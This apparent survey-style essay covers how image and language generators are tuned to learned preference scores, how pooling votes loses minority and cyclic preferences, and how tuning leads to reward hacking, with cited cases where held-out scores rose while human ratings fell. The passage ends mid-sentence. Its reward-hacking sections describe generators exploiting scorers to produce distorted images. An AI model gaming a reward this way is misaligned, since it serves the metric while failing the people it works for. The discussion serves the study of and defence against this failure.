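# Aligning generative models with diverse human preferences: what tests on a few reward models can show

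## How a generator is tuned to a preference score

Preference tuning is a late stage in training image and language models. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of pictures or text, which teaches it to produce similar material, both good and bad. They then adjust this model, called the generator, toward outputs that people prefer. The generator turns a prompt such as "a fox in the snow" into an image or a passage of text. People cannot judge every output produced during tuning, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a function that gives each output a score meant to predict human preference. They then train the generator to produce outputs that score well.

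In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this scheme to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model fitted to those choices supplied the rest of the feedback, so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Language model developers adopted the approach, and image model developers followed.

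### From votes to a score

The raw material is mostly votes between two outputs, because people often find it easier to choose than to put a number on either one. The usual bridge from votes to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of output A beating output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring output has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

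The reward model is a neural network fitted to the recorded votes. It scores both outputs in a pair, and the formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the choice the person made. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible; the loss for a single vote is −log P(winner beats loser). Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a voter answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Some datasets record ties, which count as half a vote for each output.

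The formula uses only the difference between two outputs' scores, so adding the same constant to every output's score for a given prompt changes nothing, and a score of 22 has no meaning on its own. It also gives each output one score, whoever is judging. A predicted 73% preference for A could therefore describe a crowd in which everyone leans mildly toward A, or one in which 73% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Single scores also can't represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model trained on votes pooled across people, with the same score for every user, is called a general reward model.

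### The objective and its solution

Simply maximising the score works badly. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those people voted on, and a generator free to go anywhere will find outputs that score high and look worse, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore keep the tuned generator close to the reference model, which is the generator as it stood before preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective for language models, which in slightly simplified notation is:

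maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an output, p the tuned generator's probabilities and p₀ the reference model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned generator's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, and the whole term, including β, is called the KL penalty.

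This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In its ideal form, tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score, and divides by Z(x), the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. This only reweights the reference model's outputs, so an output that the reference model would never produce still has probability zero, whatever its score.

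The value of β also affects how often the tuned generator produces the output that a minority prefers. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and A's score is higher by 1, so that 73% of votes go to A. With β = 1, the tuned generator produces A 2.7 times as often as B, so A makes up 73% of the two outputs, the same as its share of the votes. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and B almost disappears even though the reward model has made no error.

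### Three ways to pursue it

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real generator, since it is a sum over every possible output. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution in ways that depend on how the generator works. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over tens of steps to leave an image. Flow-matching models are closely related and also turn noise into an image.

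In reinforcement learning, the generator produces several outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Language models need a method like this because tokens are discrete, so a small change in the network does not translate smoothly into a small change in the text. For images, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each denoising step as an action in a chain of decisions, with a reward only at the end. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and each image is judged by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set, so the method adds randomness at every step to give the generator alternatives to try. It also cuts the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to save computation. When Liu and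 colleagues trained on a preference reward without the KL penalty, measured image quality held up but the variety of the images collapsed.

Backpropagating through the reward model uses more information about each image than its score alone. The reward model is a smooth function of the picture, so one can calculate how each part of the picture should change to raise the score, then carry that calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this at one step chosen at random from the last ten of forty, because scores before about step 30 do not reliably separate good images from bad. Instead of a KL penalty, it adds the original training loss on ordinary captioned pictures. DRaFT, the method of *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), can go back through all 50 sampling steps or only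 the last few. It reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). However, backpropagating through the reward model takes more memory and, according to *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is more prone to reward hacking.

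Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Part of its appeal is practical: the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) counts among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning its instability, its need for fresh samples at every update and the several large models it keeps running. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around to express the reward through the generator:

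r(x, y) = β · log(p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that can be computed directly from the votes. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the generator currently ranks the pair wrongly. However, the probability a diffusion model assigns to a finished image is hard to compute. Diffusion-DPO, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes it, replaces the loss over whole denoising paths with an upper bound and estimates that bound from ordinary denoising errors. In effect, it trains the generator to improve on the reference model's denoising more for the preferred image than for the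 rejected one.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the reinforcement-learning and backpropagation methods for image models estimate the same target, the reference model tilted by the exponential of the expected reward. Backpropagation uses the reward model's gradient to estimate the direction that increases the reward. This estimate has little random error but is strongly biased while the image is still mostly noise. Reinforcement learning estimates the direction from random variations and their scores, which is unbiased but noisy, increasingly so toward the end of denoising. DPO rests on the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption. The choice of method affects the compute required, the stability of training and how much variety the outputs retain, but it adds no information about what people like. All of that information comes from the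 votes, either directly or through the reward model.

### The reward models that image papers reuse

Most research groups download one of a few public reward models instead of collecting their own votes. The oldest in common use, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, was trained on averaged ratings from 1 to 10 rather than on votes, and it scores the image without using the prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs its origins from public documents and an unlisted video. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on rankings by hired annotators. PickScore was trained on data from a web application in which people typed prompts and chose between the resulting images (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023, *Pick-a-Pic*). The first version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) was trained on 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord.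 *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) then enlarged the data.

| Reward model | Judgements collected | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Ratings of 428,632 images, about 60% of them photographs from a contest website | Members of that English-language site; 294 and 18 AI enthusiasts for the two smaller sets |
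| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts | Annotators recruited through a data company |
| PickScore | 583,747 training examples on 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of the web application |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 choices over 433,760 images | A team of 57 contractors |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users' own selections |

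Ma and colleagues filtered the HPSv3 data further, training only on pairs with annotator agreement above 95%. This produces clean labels, but it also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

Feng and colleagues tested how well these reward models predict human votes on 54,170 pairs of images from four benchmarks. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred image higher, which would be 50% by chance. ImageReward averaged 65.3%, PickScore 69.5%, HPSv2 70.1% and HPSv3 74.8%. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among voters, since two of ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. A general vision-language model can also be prompted to act as judge, but Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, found such judges up to 10% worse than the learned scorers on the PickScore and HPS datasets.

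Papers tend to use the same few reward models and automatic measures. Flow-GRPO's experiment on human preference trains on one reward model, PickScore, and checks the results with four other automatic measures: the aesthetic score, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and an image-quality metric called DeQA. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) also uses PickScore as the reward to tune the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Feng and colleagues train on HPSv3 and ImageReward, and their main comparison reports both, along with two measures of perceptual quality, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of work around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. The gains they list for image generators are repeatedly measured with PickScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward and GenEval, an automatic check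 that an image shows the right objects in the right number, colour and place.

### Four things "generalises" can mean

Researchers who tune a generator on one or two preference scores and report improvement on a handful often conclude that their method generalises. "Generalises" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

It can mean that the result holds on new prompts. This is the easiest claim to test, and researchers routinely test it for both reward models and generators. Kirstain and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for validation and testing, each from a different user, and trained on examples with other prompts. On the test half, PickScore reached 70.5% under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for ties, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. But the split did not separate users, so a test user's other votes could be in the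 training data.

A held-out reward model, one not used to train the generator, can test whether a gain in preference score carries over. Flow-GRPO runs this check with ImageReward after training on PickScore. How much the check shows depends on how differently the two models score images, and both are meant to predict what a pool of voters likes overall.

A stronger claim is about a criterion the generator was never trained on. Testing it changes what is measured, not just which reward model measures it. For example, someone may want a picture that is deliberately flat, grainy or empty, or may care most that it shows exactly seven birds. A generator could score well on every general reward model in the table and still fail that person, because none of those scores measures what they asked for.

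Finally, it can mean that the generator suits someone whose votes went into neither the reward model nor the tuning. Testing new choices by people already in the data doesn't show this. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), for example, takes the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, holds back 50 pairs from each and trains on the rest, which measures how well a method predicts the next choice of someone it already has data on. A better average over new voters isn't enough either, because the average can rise while some of those voters get images they like less. A result from Kirstain and colleagues suggests how much the person matters. They had friends and colleagues guess which image a user had chosen from the prompt and the two pictures alone, and the guessers scored 68.0%, below PickScore and not far above the 56.8% for random guessing.

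Saying that a generator is aligned with diverse human preferences implies that it works for criteria and people not represented in its tuning, but the usual tests use new prompts and a few held-out reward models. How well does tuning to a few learned scores generalize to preferences and people that had no part in producing those scores, and what would a test need to include to measure this?

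## What one score loses when people disagree

Pooling votes into one score can lose part of what people want before tuning starts, and tuning can lose much more. Suppose 60% of people prefer output A and 40% prefer output B. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these votes differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. A reward model with this gap predicts the 60/40 split exactly, so pooling has not yet lost any information about the split.

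Now tune a generator on those scores, starting from a reference model that produces A and B equally often. The exact solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β:

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of outputs that are A | Chance that four outputs include a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 7% |
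| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *MixDPO* that a β of 0.1 is a common default for DPO on language models. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule for two outputs and shows that typical settings raise the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. With no KL penalty, the optimal generator always produces the top-scoring output, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". Even at β = 1, the generator matches the vote only if the reference model produces both outputs equally often. If the reference model produced B nine times out of ten, the tuned generator would produce A 14% of the time at β = 1 and about 86% at β = 0.1.

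Whether a generator should match the vote depends partly on how many outputs each person sees. If each person receives one output and the generator has no information about them, always producing A gives 60% of people the output they prefer. Producing A 60% of the time does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching helps when people see several outputs and pick one, as users of image generators often do. At β = 1, a set of four images would usually include at least one that the minority prefers, and at β = 0.1 it rarely would. To do better with a single output, the generator needs information about the user, which personalised reward models are designed to use.

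### A cycle that no score can fit

With three outputs, pooling can fail even before tuning. Take three equal groups of people who rank the outputs as follows:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

Each voter here has consistent preferences, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. If voters compare all three pairs equally often, each output wins half of its votes, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. It then predicts 50% for comparisons that split 67 to 33, and the tuned generator produces the three outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. If voters compared A with B more often than the other pairs, A would score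 above B, so the ranking would depend on how often the developers showed people each pair.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a score can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A more flexible formula would not help when there is a cycle, because the proof already allows the scores to differ by any amount.

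It is harder to say how common cycles are. In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three outputs produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. The proof assumes at least three voters who draw their rankings independently at random. Some outputs can be favourites, but only within fixed bounds, so none can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. Real outputs often differ in quality by more than that, and a cycle among thousands of outputs may involve only ones that nobody would choose. So the theorem is a good reason to look for cycles in human votes, but it doesn't show how much damage they do.

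### Replacing the score with a contest

Nash learning from human feedback does away with the score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two outputs together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Such a model can represent all three two-to-one majorities in the cycle, because its probabilities need not come from differences between scores. The goal of tuning is then a generator that no other generator beats:

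maximise over p the minimum over q of P(p beats q)

P(p beats q) is the average probability that a person prefers an output from generator p to one from generator q. These probabilities define a two-player game in which each player chooses a generator. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

In the cycle, a generator that always produces A loses two to one to one that always produces C. A generator that produces each output a third of the time wins half the time on average against any opponent. If the opponent always produces A, this mixed generator wins with probability 1/2 when it produces A, 1/3 when it produces B and 2/3 when it produces C, which averages to 1/2. The same holds against B and C, so one third each is the solution.

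Munos and colleagues use a similar population to show how unstable the single-score solution can be. When one of their three types of people is slightly rarer than the others, one output gets a slightly higher score, and a generator tuned without a penalty produces only that output. If that type is slightly more common, the generator switches entirely to a different output. In both cases, the Nash solution produces each of the three outputs about a third of the time.

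In the 60/40 case, however, A beats B, so the unbeatable generator always produces A, which is worse for the minority than the single score was at β = 0.1. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the Nash solution consists of a single output exactly when some output beats every other by a majority. In one of their examples, three of four outputs form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them with only 51% to 53% of the vote, and the Nash solution always produces the fourth. Nash learning therefore preserves variety when no output beats all the others, but it does not protect a minority that consistently loses.

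In practice, Nash learning also uses a KL penalty, which accounts for any remaining share for B. Suppose the reference model favors neither A nor B. In the 60/40 case, the trained model then picks A 73% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and almost always with a weight of 0.01.

Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. They trained their best version against a blend of the current generator and a little of the reference model. The judge preferred its summaries to those of a conventionally tuned model 59.8% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a version trained only against the fixed reference model. The researchers say they meant to show how to implement the method, and that a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of the learned preference and reward models.

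### Diff.-NPO: the game applied to images

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapt Nash learning to diffusion models in a method called Diff.-NPO. They motivate it with cyclic preferences, which they compare to rock-paper-scissors. In each round, the generator trains to beat its own previous version. If it simply moved to the best reply each time, it could go round in circles: in the example above, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. The update therefore includes one penalty for departing from the reference model p₀ and another for departing from the previous generator pₛ. Its exact solution is:

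new p(x) ∝ exp(P(x beats pₛ)/η) · p₀(x)^(τ/η) · pₛ(x)^(1 − τ/η)

The first factor favours images that tend to win against the previous generator's images. The other two set the starting point, a blend of the reference model and the previous generator. The weight τ controls the pull toward the reference model, and η limits the size of each update. At τ/η = 1, the starting point is the reference model alone, and the method becomes Diffusion-DPO trained online, on freshly generated images. At τ/η = 0, the starting point is the previous generator alone. Hu and colleagues set τ/η to 1/2.

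Estimating how often each image would win against the previous generator takes a lot of computation, so the practical version uses a DPO-style loss on pairs. For each prompt from Pick-a-Pic, the generator makes eight images in ten denoising steps. Five automatic scorers, rather than Pick-a-Pic's users, then rank the images: PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, the LAION aesthetic score and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. The images with the best and worst average ranks become the winner and loser of the pair.

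Hu and colleagues tuned two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Each win rate below is the share of prompts on which a scorer scores the tuned generator's image higher than the original's, averaged over the same five scorers.

| Generator and test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
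| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

The averages hide differences between the scorers. On PartiPrompts, SDXL tuned with Diff.-NPO beat the original on CLIP score for only 45.8% of prompts, although its mean CLIP score rose from 35.23 to 35.34.

These results can't show that Diff.-NPO captures cyclic preferences. The five scorers could well disagree in a cycle, as the three groups of people do. When *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance metrics for language models as voters, cycles among the models appeared in 51 of 57 subject areas once the metrics included efficiency as well as accuracy. But averaging the scorers' ranks gives each image a single score, which puts the eight images in one order and removes any cycle before training begins. Training also uses only one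 pair from each group of eight, and a cycle needs at least three outputs. The evaluation can't reveal cyclic preferences either, because each scorer places all images on one scale and no people judged the results.

The experiments support the narrower claim that adding the previous generator to the anchor raises the average of five familiar scores. The online DPO baseline is the same method with τ/η = 1, so the comparison isolates the choice of anchor. To test the motivating claim, researchers would need human votes that form a cycle, and would have to check whether the tuned generator spreads its outputs across that cycle. Hu and colleagues suggest adding more scorers, but this would not help as long as training averages them into one rank.

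### A set of rewards that splits as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a set of reward functions whose weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. Two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 60/40 split. Three equally weighted functions, one for each ranking, reproduce the cycle exactly, even though each function is an ordinary score.

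Developers would then tune a separate generator to each function. They could pick a generator at random according to the weights, show users outputs from several, or let users choose one. Combining the functions into a weighted sum would produce a single score again, which would defeat the purpose.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the more usual approach is to cluster annotators by demographics or voting patterns and fit a reward model to each cluster. Pairwise calibration needs only the split on each pair, not who voted which way. However, different populations can produce the same splits. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits 50–50. Half the people may rank them A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half may rank them B-A-C and the other half C-A-B, which makes A everyone's second choice. A calibrated set can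 therefore match the votes without recovering the groups behind them.

Halpern and colleagues measure calibration error as the squared difference between the share of functions and the share of people that prefer a given response, averaged over pairs. They prove that the number of functions needed to bring this error down to ε grows no faster than 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in the worst case, so they build an approximate one by adding one function at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. They tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets of text comparisons, one of which used scores from models instead of human annotators. The average share of annotators who sided with the majority ranged from 63% to 84% across the datasets, counting those model scores as annotators.

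On new prompts, two to four functions were often enough to beat the best possible single function that always sides with the majority. That baseline is weak because, on a 60/40 pair, it amounts to predicting 100% for A, which gives a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has no error. On each pair in the cycle, the Bradley-Terry error is only about 0.03. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the set predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model. The set may still help when generators are tuned, since a low β nearly eliminates the minority's output when there is one generator and one score, but not when a separate generator serves the minority's function. Halpern and colleagues did not tune those generators. Instead, they had the functions rank 100 candidate responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed substantially.

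### Larger reward models and calibration

A single reward model may cope better with disagreement if it is larger. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared a reward model trained on a mixture of five sets of text preferences with separate models trained on each set. The sets covered helpfulness, harmlessness, general assistant conversations, question answering with web sources, and summarisation. The mixed model was less accurate than the separate models on all five sets when the models had 1.4 billion parameters, but more accurate on three of them when the models had 7 billion.

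The mixed model's accuracy rose with size, but its calibration did not consistently improve. Zeng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy was 64.8% at 1.4 billion parameters, 66.6% at 2.8 billion and 72.4% at 7 billion, while calibration error was 0.018, 0.015 and 0.028. Adjusting the weight of each dataset during training halved the calibration error at 7 billion parameters and left accuracy almost unchanged. They also used the reward models trained with and without reweighting to select training responses for a language model. GPT-4 rated the language model trained with the reweighted reward model better in 45% of comparisons and the other language model better in 32%.

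"Diversified" here means drawn from different datasets, not from different people judging the same pair. A larger model can use the prompt to identify a summarisation task and score the output by the standard for summaries. But if its only inputs are the prompt and output, a model of any size will give that output the same score for everyone, even when two people disagree about it.

Low calibration error doesn't rule out the problem either. Suppose a model predicts, for every pair in a group, that 60% of people will prefer the first response. In half the pairs 90% prefer it, and in the other half 30% do. The average is 60%, so the model's calibration error is zero, even though its prediction is wrong for every pair. Pairwise calibration is stricter because it compares the prediction with the vote on each pair.

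### Where one score may be enough

These losses shrink as agreement grows. If 95% of people prefer A, a low β still nearly eliminates B, but it fails 5% of people instead of 40%. HPSv3 was trained only on pairs like this, with agreement above 95%. A single score also needs less data and computation than a set of rewards with a generator for each.

Some disagreement is error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences often contain cycles but keeps a Bradley-Terry score as an approximation. It corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. On subjective comparisons, its combination of human and language-model annotation reached 84% in a check of human agreement, against 76% for human annotation alone. Correcting these labels is reasonable when the cycles come from careless or borderline votes, but in the case of the three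 groups above, it would treat people's clear preferences as mistakes.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tests which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. Two panels of five professional designers ranked images from four generators on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. The designers agreed about as much as people do about sushi or films, and much less than annotators do about general image quality. Even so, cycles were no more common on any criterion than random rankings would produce, and Zhu and colleagues expect one pooled score to work better than a mixture. This is fairly good evidence that these designers don't fall into large groups whose preferences combine to form cycles. It is weaker evidence against minorities in general, because a 60/40 split creates no cycle and a panel of five can easily miss a small group.

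Imai and colleagues estimate the spread of preferences during tuning, using a modified DPO that learns how much the strength of preference varies across comparisons. The estimated variation shrank quickly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and remained wider on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to capture differences in values. They compared each tuned model with a version trained only to imitate example responses from the same dataset (supervised fine-tuning). On PRISM, one variant of the method raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against that version from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 62.3%. On the Anthropic data, the same variant lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, although another variant raised it slightly. The method assumes that people share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, so it still cannot represent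 the 40% who prefer B.

Developers can measure disagreement directly only if several people judge the same pair. Zhu and colleagues point out that each comparison in HPSv2's training data has one annotator. A pair that would split people 60/40 is therefore recorded as a win for one image or the other.

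## Training on one reward model and judging by others

A reward model can mislead even where people agree, because tuning can lead to reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better output. Later, the generator produces outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features that were only correlated with quality in that data.

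The training reward can't reveal this by itself, because it rises either way. Researchers therefore use a cross-reward test, tracking the scores of held-out reward models as training goes on. A simple sum shows what the test can detect. Suppose reward model i gives an output the score

scoreᵢ = q + s + eᵢ

Suppose reward model i gives an output the score q + s + eᵢ, where q is the output's quality as people on average would judge it, s is error that the reward models share, and eᵢ is error peculiar to model i. If training on model 1 raises only e₁, a held-out model's score stays flat, which exposes the hacking. But if q falls by 1 while s rises by 2, every model's score rises by 1 even though the images got worse. A gain on a held-out model therefore shows that the generator did more than exploit errors peculiar to model 1, but human judges are needed to tell whether the gain came from q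 or s.

### Four training rewards and the same distorted objects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Janus-Pro, an open model that produces both images and text. They tuned it by reinforcement learning on four different rewards: the preference score HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects named in the prompt; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and Grounding DINO together. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the charts for HPS stop at 1,200 because its measures collapse soon afterwards.

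Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the object-detection and prompt-match scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward's score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and the image-quality metric DeQA. PickScore, UnifiedReward and the prompt-match metric VQAScore did not rise consistently under any reward. The PickScore result is the most informative because PickScore and HPS were both trained on people's choices between images, yet training on HPS did not consistently raise PickScore.

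The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes with the named objects in the middle. But under all four settings, Hong and colleagues found malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Tuning can still improve the images overall. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o grades images for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored higher on all three after tuning than before, whichever reward it was trained on. With 7 billion parameters, HPS training raised the aesthetics grade from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. By these grades, the larger model's HPS run is a clear case of reward hacking, and the smaller model's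 runs are improvements with side effects.

### What the reward models failed to detect

Hong and colleagues built 202 pairs of images to find out why no reward prevented the distortions. Each pair had one image that human judges considered free of artifacts and one that contained them. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
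|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Reward models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. HPS and DeQA did about as well as chance. ORM and Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, and were right in about three quarters of the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute such ties to compressing many aspects of quality into one number. If a sound object and a broken one earn the same reward, training does not discourage the broken one. MANIQA and the aesthetic score are more worrying, because they favoured the distorted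 image in about 60% of pairs.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, shown in the last row, as a remedy. It prompts a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether an image contains artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" relative to "yes" as the score. An automatic procedure refines the question without retraining the model. It starts with a one-line question, rewrites it based on the images that the model misclassified, and keeps the wordings that best predict the labels on about 200 examples.

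Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards raised WISE realism at both model sizes. In the larger model's HPS run, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661 while the aesthetics grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582. Consistency never changed by more than 0.025. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetics grade to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, a score can fall because the images improved. Model judges graded all of these images, so the results don't show how much people would notice the difference.

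Combining HPS with Grounding DINO had already made training steadier and beaten either reward alone on WISE's overall score at both model sizes. This was only a partial fix. Training still favoured gains in HPS, which kept the colours saturated, and neither reward reliably penalises a malformed object. Combining rewards doesn't expose a fault that all of them miss. ArtifactReward helped because it added new information, but someone first had to notice the distortions and label examples of them.

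### Held-out scores that rose while human ratings fell

The most direct evidence on shared error comes from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used five methods to tune the image generator FLUX.1-dev on one reward model, HPS v2.1. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human evaluation of the results. Five annotators graded the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last column gives the share of top grades for overall quality.

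| Generator | HPS v2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV backpropagate through the reward model, and DanceGRPO uses reinforcement learning. Direct-Align is Shen and colleagues' own backpropagation method, which can also train on the early, noisy stages of an image. All four raised both held-out scores and so would pass a cross-reward test, yet people gave their images fewer top grades than the untuned generator's. DRaFT-LV's drop is small enough to be noise, but the other three are harder to dismiss as noise. People also rated SRPO's images excellent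 more than seven times as often as Direct-Align's, although the two methods have almost the same PickScore.

SRPO, short for Semantic Relative Preference Optimization, builds on Direct-Align but changes the reward. It scores each image twice with HPS, once with a wanted quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. HPS computes its score from the match between a vector for the image and a vector for the text, so the difference is:

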